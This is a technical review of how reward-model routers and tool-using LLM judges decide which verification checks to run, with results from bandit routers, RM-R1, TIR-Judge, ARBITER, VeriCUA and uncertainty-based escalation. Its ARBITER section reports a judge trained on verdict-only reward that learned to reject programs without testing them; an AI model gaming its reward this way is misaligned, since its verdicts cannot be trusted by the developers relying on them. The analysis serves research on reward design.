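| On-topic answers | 328 | 95.73% | 92.07% | −12 | 95.73% |
| All | 2,939 | 87.65% | 87.92% | +8 | 89.55% |

Some of what the router learned about maths carried over to the new benchmark. On precise instructions, however, it scored 65.60%, below both random choice (65.96%) and the best reward model in that category (70.92%). This is worrying for a router that chooses checks, because a constraint check should be most useful on precise instructions.

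A fixed rule that sent each category to its best reward model would score 89.55% (the bottom right figure), getting 48 more pairs right than the trained router. The rule has an unfair advantage because it picks the models using the test results, but it makes only five choices, and some of the differences between models are large. If prompts come with reliable category labels, a developer should try such a rule before training a router.

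Replacing the 135-million-parameter encoder with a 500-million-parameter one raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 87.92% to 88.06%, a difference of four pairs. More varied training data would probably help more, as Wu and Lu also suspect. For a router that chooses checks, that means including enough pairs on which each check corrects the verdict, as Zhang and colleagues did when they added maths and code.

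### Updating the router during training

Responses change as the policy model trains, so they may stop resembling the router's training data even if they did at first. To adapt, an online router learns from the results of its own choices. It gets a result only for the reward model it picked, which makes the task a *bandit problem*. The router has to balance using the reward model that looks best so far against trying others that might be better.

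LASER was the first bandit router for reward models, according to Wu and Lu. For each batch of 16 prompts, it averages the prompts' embeddings into a vector $c$ and picks one reward model for the whole batch. It uses an algorithm called LinUCB, which chooses the model $k$ with the highest value of

$$c^\top \hat{\theta}_k + \alpha \sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$$

The first term is the predicted benefit of using model $k$ on such prompts. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the router collects more data on that model's performance on similar prompts. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the router explores.

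With LASER choosing among four reward models, Llama-3-8B averaged 76.32% on three reasoning benchmarks, against 74.87% with the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench and 73.65% with an average of all four scores. But in Wu and Lu's tests with their own pool of reward models, a policy model trained with LASER scored lower on all five benchmarks than one trained with the best single reward model.

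Wu and Lu also found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches and stopped trying the others. They suggest it had too few observations of each model and the inputs were too similar. By contrast, on user prompts, Nguyen and colleagues' router chose one reward model about half the time for maths but used others more for creative writing. They put prompts from only one category in each batch, which may have made the differences between categories easier to learn. Mixed batches blur those differences because the router receives only the batch's average embedding.

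Routers other than bandits can also collapse into always choosing one option. In *RouterWorld* (2026), a test of routing between language models, a trained router called Graph-Router scored 67.95%, the same as always choosing Qwen. Counting how often the router selects each option makes this easy to catch.

To encourage exploration, BayesianRouter uses *Thompson sampling* and makes a separate choice for every pair. It keeps a range of plausible weights for each reward model, in the form of a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. For each pair, it draws one set of weights per model at random and selects the model with the highest resulting score:

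$$\mathbf{w}_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n), \qquad n^* = \arg\max_n \; \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{w}_n$$

A model that the router has rarely tried has a wide distribution, so its sampled score is sometimes high enough that the router tries it again. After each batch, the router updates the distributions of the models it used.

Wu and Lu start the online router from the offline one by setting each initial mean $\mu_n$ to the vector $E_n$ learned from the labelled pairs. They set the initial variance to 0.02 and the variance of the observation noise to 1. If $\mathbf{h}$ has length 1, the starting estimate then counts for as much as $1/0.02 = 50$ observations of similar pairs, so new observations can still change it, but only if they are consistent.

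Wu and Lu tested the combined router by replaying the RewardBench 2 pairs as if they were training data. It picked a reward model that gave the right verdict on 88.23% of pairs, compared with 87.92% for the offline router alone and 85.68% for the online router without the offline starting point. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the labelled data, and online updating added nine correct verdicts.

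In actual training, the combined router gave the best results on all five benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, the policy model reached 75.66%, compared with 74.53% with the best single reward model, a difference of about 15 problems.

### The trouble with training loss as a reward

An online router needs feedback on its choices, but nobody labels the policy model's new responses during training. LASER and BayesianRouter instead use the policy model's training loss, counting a lower loss as a better choice of reward model.

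Both systems train the policy model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to favour the response that the reward model preferred. In Wu and Lu's setup, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Here $m$ measures how far the policy model has moved towards the preferred response over the other one since training began. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss shows the reward model gave clear, consistent rankings that the policy model could learn from. They also point out that a policy model usually starts with some ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

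But a low loss may just mean that the reward model prefers the same response as the policy model. Suppose the policy model favours the long, inaccurate Qomolangma bio, with a margin of 1. A reward model that also prefers this bio produces a loss of 0.31, while one that correctly prefers the other bio produces a loss of 1.31. The router would learn to choose the reward model that was wrong. Before the first update, $m$ is 0 because the policy model hasn't changed yet, so the loss is 0.69 whichever response the reward model picks and can't be used to compare reward models.

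The loss is also noisy, because some pairs are harder to learn than others. BayesianRouter subtracts the batch's average loss, but this corrects only for the difficulty of the batch as a whole. Without the offline starting point, its accuracy was 85.68%, which is 1.2 points above random choice and almost the same as a majority vote.

Wu and Lu tried a more informative reward. They computed the loss that each of the four reward models would have produced on the same pair, and gave the router a reward of 1 if its chosen model's loss was no higher than the average. Accuracy without the offline starting point rose to 87.72%, close to the best single reward model's 87.65%. This method requires running all four reward models on every pair, which is the computation that routing was meant to avoid. Comparing against three randomly chosen models gave 87.38%.

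The improved reward still measures agreement with the policy model. Each reward model can pick only one of two responses, so the loss on a pair has two possible values, and reward models that agree with the policy model get the lower one. The reward's good result on RewardBench 2 suggests that the policy model's preferences were often right there. The same reward would work badly for choosing checks, because their main purpose in training is to catch the policy model's confident errors.

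A bandit can learn well when its reward reflects real success. Raj and colleagues also used LinUCB, to choose between two language models, with a reward based on the verifier's result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the router gained 9.9 points over random choice with a suitable verifier and almost nothing with the patch verifier. Going through the same tasks eight times made learning easier, but only the feedback differed between the two cases.

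A developer could get better feedback on the router by regularly running every check on a small random sample of new response pairs and comparing the verdicts with reliable labels. At the earlier prices, running both checks on 2% of inputs would add about \$0.0005 per input, roughly what the router costs. Stored reference answers and unit tests can supply many of the labels for maths and code. For biographies and other open-ended prompts, annotators would need to look up the facts.

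## Judges trained to decide when to call a check

A judge can choose its own checks as it works, whereas a separate router chooses them before the judging starts. The judge is a language model that reads the prompt and the responses, reasons in writing, and can pause at any point to run code, search or inspect something. It reads the result and continues until it gives a verdict. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train the judge when to pause, by sampling many attempts, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

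On the Qomolangma prompt, such a judge could count the words in both bios, find that A breaks the limit, and stop without looking up the height. A router that had chosen both checks in advance would also have run the fact check.

This design has no thresholds or labels for individual checks. Instead, the judge learns from the scoring rule when to call a check, so its decisions depend on what the developer rewards.

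### RM-R1: a label that selects the procedure

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges that have no external tools but choose between two ways of judging. The system prompt tells the judge to first label each task Reasoning or Chat. Reasoning covers maths, code and questions that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended and factual conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help.

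On a Reasoning task, the judge solves the problem and compares both responses with its own solution. On a Chat task, it writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and compares the responses on those criteria. Solving the problem is a kind of check the judge carries out in its own text, so the Reasoning or Chat label acts as a router with two options.

At first the label is only an instruction in the prompt. Two stages of training then reinforce it. Chen and colleagues collected almost 9,000 worked judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had OpenAI's o3 correct the roughly one quarter that were wrong, and trained the judge to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge that mislabels a task but reaches the right verdict still receives the full reward.

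An ablation with a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench isolates the effect of the labelling step. The first two versions use only reinforcement learning, without the worked judgements.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, no label | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| Rubrics and label | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
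| Full RM-R1 | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Adding the label raised the average by 0.7 points. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. The Reasoning label comes with an instruction to solve the problem first, which may account for more of the gain than the labelling itself.

Some versions of RM-R1 don't use the label. Chen and colleagues built them on models that already reason at length and simply asked them for a verdict. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, and the labelled version of the same size averaged 81.2%. The underlying models differ too much for a clean comparison, but a strong reasoning model evidently doesn't need the label to judge well.

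The label also can't make up for a missing tool. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge labels the task Chat, gives accuracy the most weight, and marks one response down for listing vision loss, which it calls untypical. Vision loss is a known complication of the disease. The judge was right to focus on accuracy, but it could check the response only against its own memory.

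### TIR-Judge: a penalty for calling on some prompts

TIR-Judge has a real tool, a Python interpreter. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on about 26,000 preference pairs covering maths, code, instruction-following, general helpfulness and safety. The reward combines three terms, each either 0 or 1:

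- The correctness reward $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label.
- The format reward $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout. On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the judge must also have called no tool.
- The tool reward $R_t$ is 1 if all the code ran without errors and the judge made no more than three calls.

The total is

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_f = 1 \text{ and } R_t = 1]\right)$$

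where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong verdict scores 0. A right verdict scores 1 if the judge met both other conditions and 0.1 if it didn't. If the judge runs code on a request for interview advice and then picks the right response, it loses nine tenths of its reward.

No term in the reward gives the judge credit for making a call. A judge that writes no code satisfies the tool term automatically, while one that writes code risks an error. The only incentive to run code is that it might make the verdict right. Later, when Xu and colleagues selected successful attempts for further training, they kept the shortest one or the one with the fewest calls.

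The no-tool rule is a rule-based trigger applied during training. The developer must know each training prompt's category to use it, but the finished judge can, in principle, decide whether to use the tool on unlabelled prompts. How much the judge decides is less clear. The paper prints one set of judging prompts that offers Python and another that asks whether the response is harmless, without mentioning Python. If the system uses the second set for safety prompts, part of the routing happens before the judge reads anything.

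The table shows how training affects an 8-billion-parameter judge that picks the better of two responses. The middle column gives results for the same model with access to Python but no training in how to use it.

| Benchmark | Subject | No tool | Tool, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Maths | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| IFEval | Testable instructions | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
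| IFBench | Mixed constraints | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench | Programs | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |

Without training, access to Python helped in maths but lowered accuracy on IFBench and on code. Findeis and colleagues had a similar result when they let GPT-4o use tools freely. After training, the gains over the model with no tool were largest on testable instructions and maths, where a script can settle the question, and smallest on the two knowledge benchmarks, where it usually can't. Learning when to run code doesn't replace checking facts. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, the judge scored 64.8%, compared with 84.6% for the Skywork reward model, which has no tools, although the judge was choosing among all the responses at once.

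Some of these gains come from training in judging itself rather than from the tool. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained a text-only version on the same data. The version with Python was consistently better on reasoning and instruction-following, which is good evidence that code helps on those tasks. The text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. But accuracy doesn't show how often the judge ran code in each domain, so we can't tell from it whether the judge learned not to run code where it was useless.

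### ARBITER: how a verdict-only reward removed the checks

A failed training run provides the clearest evidence on what a correctness reward teaches. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a judge for competitive programming. It reads a problem and one candidate program, can run its own tests in a sandbox, and either accepts the program or names a type of failure. Of its 20,000 training programs, 85% were faulty.

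In a diagnostic run, Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no calls grew from 45% to over 70%.

A judge that rejects every program without looking at it is right 85% of the time on such data, so its average reward is 0.85. Suppose that testing lets a half-trained judge reach the right verdict on 75% of programs, good and bad alike. Its average reward when it tests is then 0.75. Testing lowers the reward, compared with rejecting everything, until it makes the judge right more than 85% of the time.

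The training method makes this worse. It samples 16 attempts at the same program and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a faulty program, an attempt that rejects without testing scores the same as one that finds the bug, and both score higher than one that tests carefully, misses the bug and accepts. A judge that rejects without testing therefore never loses reward on faulty programs. Testing raises the reward only on correct programs, which make up 15% of the data.

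Deng and colleagues replaced this with a reward for evidence. To reject a program, the judge has to supply a short script that generates an input on which the program fails. (Programs that don't compile are exempt.) A correct rejection earns its reward in parts:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a faulty program | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal under the problem's rules | 0.10 |
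| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| The judge names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Blind rejection now earns about 0.04 on average instead of 0.85. Rejecting everything with a legal but harmless input earns about 0.17. Blind acceptance earns 0.15, because a correct acceptance still scores 1 without any evidence. Deng and colleagues tolerate this last loophole because no test can prove a program correct.

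With the new reward, the share of faulty programs for which the judge found a failing input rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. On the researchers' own benchmark, USACO-Judge, which includes both correct and faulty programs, verdict accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. The judge kept using its tools, averaging between 14 and 19 turns per program, slightly more than before training.

This is strong evidence that the new reward works and reasonable evidence about why the old one failed, although the failure comes from a single run on heavily unbalanced data. A training set with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs would have removed most of the benefit of guessing, but the paper doesn't report that test. Anyone who trains a judge on preference pairs can easily get this balance by randomising which response comes first, but the judge could still learn other shortcuts. If the shorter response is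 better in 85% of pairs, for example, the judge can learn to pick the shorter one without running the word count.

ARBITER's remedy also depends on verifying the evidence. A private system runs the judge's input through a validator and a reference solution. A word count could be checked to the same standard, since a script can confirm that a bio has 132 words. For a claim about a mountain's height, the judge would have to return a source, and the developer would need a way to test whether the source is reliable and supports the claim.

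The new reward teaches ARBITER to look for evidence, but not when doing so isn't worth the effort. Deng and colleagues tried to limit effort by penalizing long successful attempts. Applied continuously, the penalty eventually reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7, but the share of faulty programs broken also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%, so they switched the penalty on and off during training.

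### VeriCUA: different rewards for looking and not looking

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a judge for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The judge's reward directly includes its decision whether to inspect the computer. The judge receives the agent's actions and last few screenshots, writes a short list of conditions for success, and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can then give a verdict or send the unresolved conditions to a second model, the probe, which inspects the computer and reports back. The judge can call the probe at most twice, and training changes only the judge.

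Wang and colleagues argue that a correctness reward gives a right verdict the same score whether or not the judge probed first. Each case allows only one attempt, because probing can change what is on the computer and replaying the agent's actions may not restore it. Developers therefore can't compare attempts with and without a probe on the same case, so the reward itself has to reflect whether probing was worthwhile.

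The table compares the resulting scores with a verdict-only reward and with TIR-Judge's.

| Reward | Right, no call | Right, with call | Wrong, no call | Wrong, with call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TIR-Judge, safety and general helpfulness | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TIR-Judge, other prompts | 1 | 1 (0.1 if code fails or calls exceed three) | 0 | 0 |
| VeriCUA | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

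VeriCUA also gives −1 for an unresolved or unreadable verdict. Leaving those aside, the scores imply a threshold for probing. Let $p$ be the chance that an immediate verdict is right and $q$ the chance that it is right after a probe. The expected rewards are

$$\text{no probe: } p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad \text{probe: } 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

so probing pays when $q > 1.7p - 0.4$. If a probe would settle the matter for certain ($q = 1$), the judge should still skip it when it is more than about 82% sure. If a probe would reveal nothing ($q = p$), the judge should nevertheless send one when it is less than 57% sure, because a wrong verdict costs less after probing. These numbers encode a view of how much a missed check and a needless call cost. A developer who copied them for a fact check would be adopting that view too, whatever the search actually cost.

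On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the true outcome 73.7% of the time with prompting alone, 79.4% after imitating a stronger model and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues barred the trained judge from probing, its agreement fell to 74.1%, so probing added about eight points. The judge trained only on desktop tasks, but it also improved by 4.0 points on mobile tasks. On web tasks the gain was 1.25 points, or five verdicts out of 400.

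Wang and colleagues also used the judge to supply rewards while another agent trained. In that setting, the trained judge tried to probe less often than the prompted version (4.3% of cases against 5.7%) and had higher agreement (81.4% against 77.8%). Part of the improvement came from clearer requests, since the share of probes that failed to start fell from 16.6% to 3.2%. These comparisons test the training as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of the uneven rewards.

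*ARM-Thinker* applies the same general approach to images and long documents. It trains a reward model jointly to judge accurately and to decide when to crop an image or retrieve a page, and reports an average improvement of 16.2% on reward-modelling benchmarks. That figure includes the benefit of having the tools at all, so it is weak evidence that learning when to use them helps.

### What a correctness reward leaves out

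A correctness reward provides some information about when to call a check. If a judge makes several attempts at one pair and only those that count words reach the right verdict, training will reinforce counting. TIR-Judge's gains on testable instructions probably arose this way. The reward doesn't provide this information when every attempt is right. On the Qomolangma pair, an attempt that picks B because it is short and one that counts the words both score 1, so the judge doesn't learn whether the count was needed or wasteful.

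Each remedy fills this gap with a preference that the developer chose. TIR-Judge's reward discourages code on two categories of prompt, even in the occasional case where code would help, such as a general request with a word limit. ARBITER's reward encourages evidence for every rejection, however obvious the fault. VeriCUA's reward discourages probes when the judge is confident, which works only if that confidence is justified. A judge trained on one of these rewards learns the developer's preference as well as whatever it can learn about the checks from the data.

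Text responses allow a more direct approach than VeriCUA could use, because reading them doesn't change them. A developer can sample many attempts at the same pair and subtract the price of each call from the correctness reward, which gives the net value $u_i(S)$ from the headroom measurement. Attempts without a call then score higher when both kinds are right, while attempts with a call score much higher when only they are right. The preference for fewer calls is set by a price the developer can justify from actual bills. This is untested, and the ARBITER run suggests that where a shortcut already earns most of the reward, a price on calls would make the judge abandon them even faster. It would be safer to start with no price and add one once the judge uses its tools well.

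### Cost and inspection compared with a separate router

Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They rebuilt RewardAgent, which has a separate prompted router, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it alongside TIR-Judge. On IFBench, RewardAgent scored 67.0%, and the two 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge scored 68.9% and 74.3%. The gap was much larger on JudgeBench, at 59.4% against 72.0% and 72.6%. TIR-Judge did better as a system, but it had been trained to judge while RewardAgent's language model had not, and the two systems use different checks. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the judge is better placed than a router to choose the checks.

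A judge that decides for itself when to call a check needs no extra model call for that decision, but it has to be a language model that reasons about every input. ARBITER generates 35,000 to 47,000 tokens per program, at an estimated \$0.0045, not counting input tokens or the sandbox. This adds up to about \$0.14 for 32 responses to one prompt. A separate router in front of a small reward model can send most ordinary chat straight to the base score, so that no language model has to reason about it.

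Training these judges also takes more compute. A classifier needs each check to run once on each labelled pair, whereas every update of ARBITER used 2,048 attempts, each with up to 30 tool calls. Adding a check to the catalogue means another round of reinforcement learning for the judge, but perhaps only one more output for a classifier. VeriCUA avoids some of this retraining by keeping the probe separate. Replacing a 35-billion-parameter probe with a 4-billion-parameter one left agreement at about 82%, with no retraining.

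In return, the judge can choose its next step after seeing the last result. In one of VeriCUA's examples, the task requires notes on every slide of a presentation. The judge has the probe look for a slide without notes and stops when the probe finds one.

The judge's calls are easy to review because its reasoning is readable. Calls it didn't make are harder to find, because its reasoning may not mention them. A classifier records a probability for every check, including those it skipped, and the developer can change a threshold in one line of code. In a trained judge, the equivalent threshold is spread through the parameters, so changing it requires retraining with a different reward.

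A developer can still measure both kinds of error from outside the judge. Rerunning the judge with its tools disabled, as Wang and colleagues did, shows which calls changed the verdict. To find missed checks, the developer can run the skipped check separately, add its result to the judge's context, and see whether a wrong verdict becomes right.

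## Which prompt and response features drive the choice

Any router can choose well only if some feature of its input indicates which check will help. The table lists the main candidate features and the check each one points to.

| Found in | Feature | Points to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Topic | Fact check for history, maths check for sums | The base score may already be right |
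| Prompt | Explicit constraint | Constraint check | A script can't test "friendly" |
| Prompt | Request for code | Code check | The task may be too easy to need it |
| Prompt | Difficulty | A stronger judge, or any check that can settle the answer | The check may fail on the hardest inputs too |
| Prompt | Safety content | General score, no fact check | "Kill a Python process" looks dangerous |
| Response | Checkable claims | Fact check | Both responses may make the same claims |
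| Response | Code | Code check | A fragment may not run on its own |
| Response | Refusal | General score, no fact check | The refusal may be unwarranted |
| Response | Length | Constraint check, if the prompt sets a limit | Without a limit, length mostly raises the cost of fact-checking |
| Pair | A difference in facts or in obeying a constraint | The matching check | Finding the difference takes work |
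| Pair | The scorer's uncertainty | Some check, without indicating which | The scorer can be confidently wrong |

The five prompt features are available before the policy model writes anything, although the router has to estimate one of them, difficulty. The other features are available only after the responses are finished. A survey of routing between language models, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), also separates decisions made before generation from those made after it.

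Prompt features suggest which type of check to run, but the choice should also depend on whether that check would change the verdict, and pair features are a better guide to that. BayesianRouter uses the whole pair, whereas LASER used only the prompt, and Apple's Evaluation Agent uses questions about each response. Better analysis of the prompt alone seems unlikely to be enough. In *The Routing Plateau*, ten times as much training data, larger encoders and full fine-tuning together raised the accuracy of eight prompt-only routers by an average of 1.24 points.

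RewardAgent's fact check begins with a language-model call that looks for factual disagreements. A developer can run that step alone and start the search only if it finds one.

Computing the gap between the base scores takes no extra call. With weights of 1 and checks scored from 0 to 1, a single check can change the gap in RewardAgent's formula by at most 1. If the base score puts one bio ahead by 1.5, neither check can change the winner on its own, though both together could. In best-of-n, the gap therefore helps identify checks that can't affect the choice. In training, the size of the reward also matters, so a check can still be worth running even if it can't change the winner.

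### Uncertainty as a trigger

Of the features of a response pair, the scorer's uncertainty has the most direct evidence that it should drive the choice of check. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it to decide when a small reward model should send a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

Their method relies on the fact that reinforcement learning doesn't need an absolute score for each response. It needs the *advantage*, which measures how far a response beats the average of the other responses to the same prompt. This is the same as its average lead over them. If $d_{ik}$ is the score of response $i$ minus the score of response $k$, and there are $K$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

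$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} d_{ik}$$

If a bio scores 1.0 and 0.5 higher than two others and 0.3 lower than a third, its advantage is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. The formula uses only differences, so a model that compares two responses at a time is enough for training. Predicting which of two responses people prefer is binary classification, which has good measures of uncertainty. These measures are harder to apply to individual scores, because preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Two reward models can therefore give different scores but predict all the same preferences.

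The network turns the prompt and both responses into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and a fixed random function turns that into a longer vector $\phi(\mathbf{h})$. After training, one more pass through the training pairs produces a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is small in directions that those pairs covered well. The uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda \, \phi(\mathbf{h})^\top \Sigma \, \phi(\mathbf{h})}$$

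where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. A pair that resembles the training data has a $u$ close to 1, and an unfamiliar pair has a higher one. The model also divides its predicted difference by $u$, which pulls its verdicts on unfamiliar pairs towards a tie.

Xu and colleagues send a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger judge, only when $u$ exceeds a threshold. This rule does not select pairs for being close in quality. Two equally good bios of a familiar kind, for example, would have a predicted difference near zero and a low $u$, and a stronger judge could add little. When DeepSeek-R1 does judge a pair, its verdict replaces the predicted difference with a fixed large value in favour of the winner, or with zero for a tie.

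### Uncertain pairs compared with random pairs

Xu and colleagues trained the small model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 6,766 preference pairs. They then compared sending uncertain pairs to the judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
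| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs produced 86% of the gain from judging all of them. On RM-Bench, judging 44.1% of pairs produced 69% of the gain from judging all pairs.

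The comparison holds the number of calls equal but not the running time, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, the system took 540 seconds when it sent the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge, and 541 seconds when it sent a random 42.5%. Selecting pairs by uncertainty scored 90.6%, and selecting them at random scored 89.1%. That 1.5-point advantage is still worthwhile, though smaller than the 2.4 points at equal numbers of calls.

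The researchers also trained a policy model with each method, using four responses per prompt and about 20,000 prompts.

| Pairs sent during training | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
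| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty did better in most comparisons, but by small margins. Sending 6.4% of pairs to a better judge at random apparently lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.6 points, which suggests that chance can move these scores by a point or more. The benchmark results are much stronger evidence than the training results.

The same threshold can send very different shares of pairs to the judge on different datasets. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the pairs in training. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose the threshold using pairs like those the system will score.

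This kind of trigger determines whether to escalate, but not which check to run. A high $u$ on the Qomolangma pair, for example, wouldn't show whether to check the height or the word count. A system with several checks could use uncertainty to decide whether to run any of them, and the other features to choose which.

### When the scorer is confidently wrong

A router that waits for uncertainty misses every error the scorer makes with confidence. This may have happened on the safety part of RewardBench. With 42.5% of all pairs sent to the judge, uncertainty reached 90.0% on safety and random selection reached 91.6%. (Some of that gap is luck, since the judge alone scored 91.1%.)

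*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured confident errors in more detail. JEV is a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each verdict, at 0.36% of the price of GPT-6. When it judged pairs in both orders, its confidence was 0.9 or higher on 19% of its errors on RewardBench and 11% on JudgeBench, so most errors would have triggered an escalation. On RM-Bench, its error rate at that confidence was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately and 7.9% when the worse one was. The longer, inaccurate Qomolangma bio could cause this kind of error.

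The results are worse for claims that the judge has to assess without evidence. On 200 general responses that people had labelled for false claims, JEV agreed with 53.5% of the labels, barely better than guessing, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence also didn't help distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56.0% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96. These responses most need a fact check, so it is risky to run one only when the judge is uncertain. It is safer to run one when the response contains checkable claims.

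*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning keeps a model's confidence in line with its accuracy, while reinforcement learning and DPO make the model overconfident. Judges like TIR-Judge and VeriCUA learn through reinforcement learning, so a developer should measure their calibration before using their confidence as a feature. Published reports may not include this information. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 don't state whether their judges' scores are calibrated.

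Confidence is still useful when the first scorer is good. Li and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance and escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On two harder sets, it had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the price. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) similarly finds that escalation is worthwhile when the first scorer is strong and well calibrated, and that a weak one has to escalate most items.

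### What existing routers respond to

Most studies of the features routers use are about choosing a language model to answer a query, so their findings apply to checks only by analogy. In these studies, routers relied on a query's topic far more than on its difficulty.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave routers easy queries that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. A router trained on human preferences sent 100% of the simplest coding and arithmetic problems to the strong model, GPT-4o, but only 20% of writing prompts. When the researchers added maths or coding keywords to writing and role-play prompts, 98% of the choices flipped on average. The paper doesn't list the keywords, so it's hard to tell whether some of them changed the task, but such a high rate suggests that the router relies on surface vocabulary.

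Newer commercial routers have a similar weakness. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 queries. It measured how closely the strength of the chosen model followed the difficulty of the query, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. No setting scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the queries from a given dataset to one model. In five settings, queries with shorter expected answers tended to go to more expensive models, even though queries with longer answers were usually harder.

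Choosing the type of check by topic is partly right, because a code check belongs on code. But you can't tell from the topic whether the check is worth running, as with the Evaluation Agent on HumanEval.

Difficulty isn't a simple trigger either. Wang and colleagues explain why with a standard model of test scores, in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a query of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gain from using a stronger model is then

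$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}} - d) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}} - d)$$

The gain from escalating a query is largest when its difficulty $d$ is halfway between the two models' abilities. It is close to zero at both extremes, since both models succeed on the easiest queries and fail on the hardest. In the paper's data, escalating the second-hardest fifth of queries gave 6.3 points higher accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth.

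The pattern also appears in judging. Li and colleagues rated each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. JEV and GPT-6 were both nearly perfect on items that no other judge missed. Both scored 9.6% on items that at least ten missed, and many of those items had doubtful labels. GPT-6 beat JEV by 15.3 points on items that six to nine missed. A check should help most where the base score often fails and the check usually succeeds. A router that always checked the hardest inputs would use much of its budget on cases that the check can't settle.

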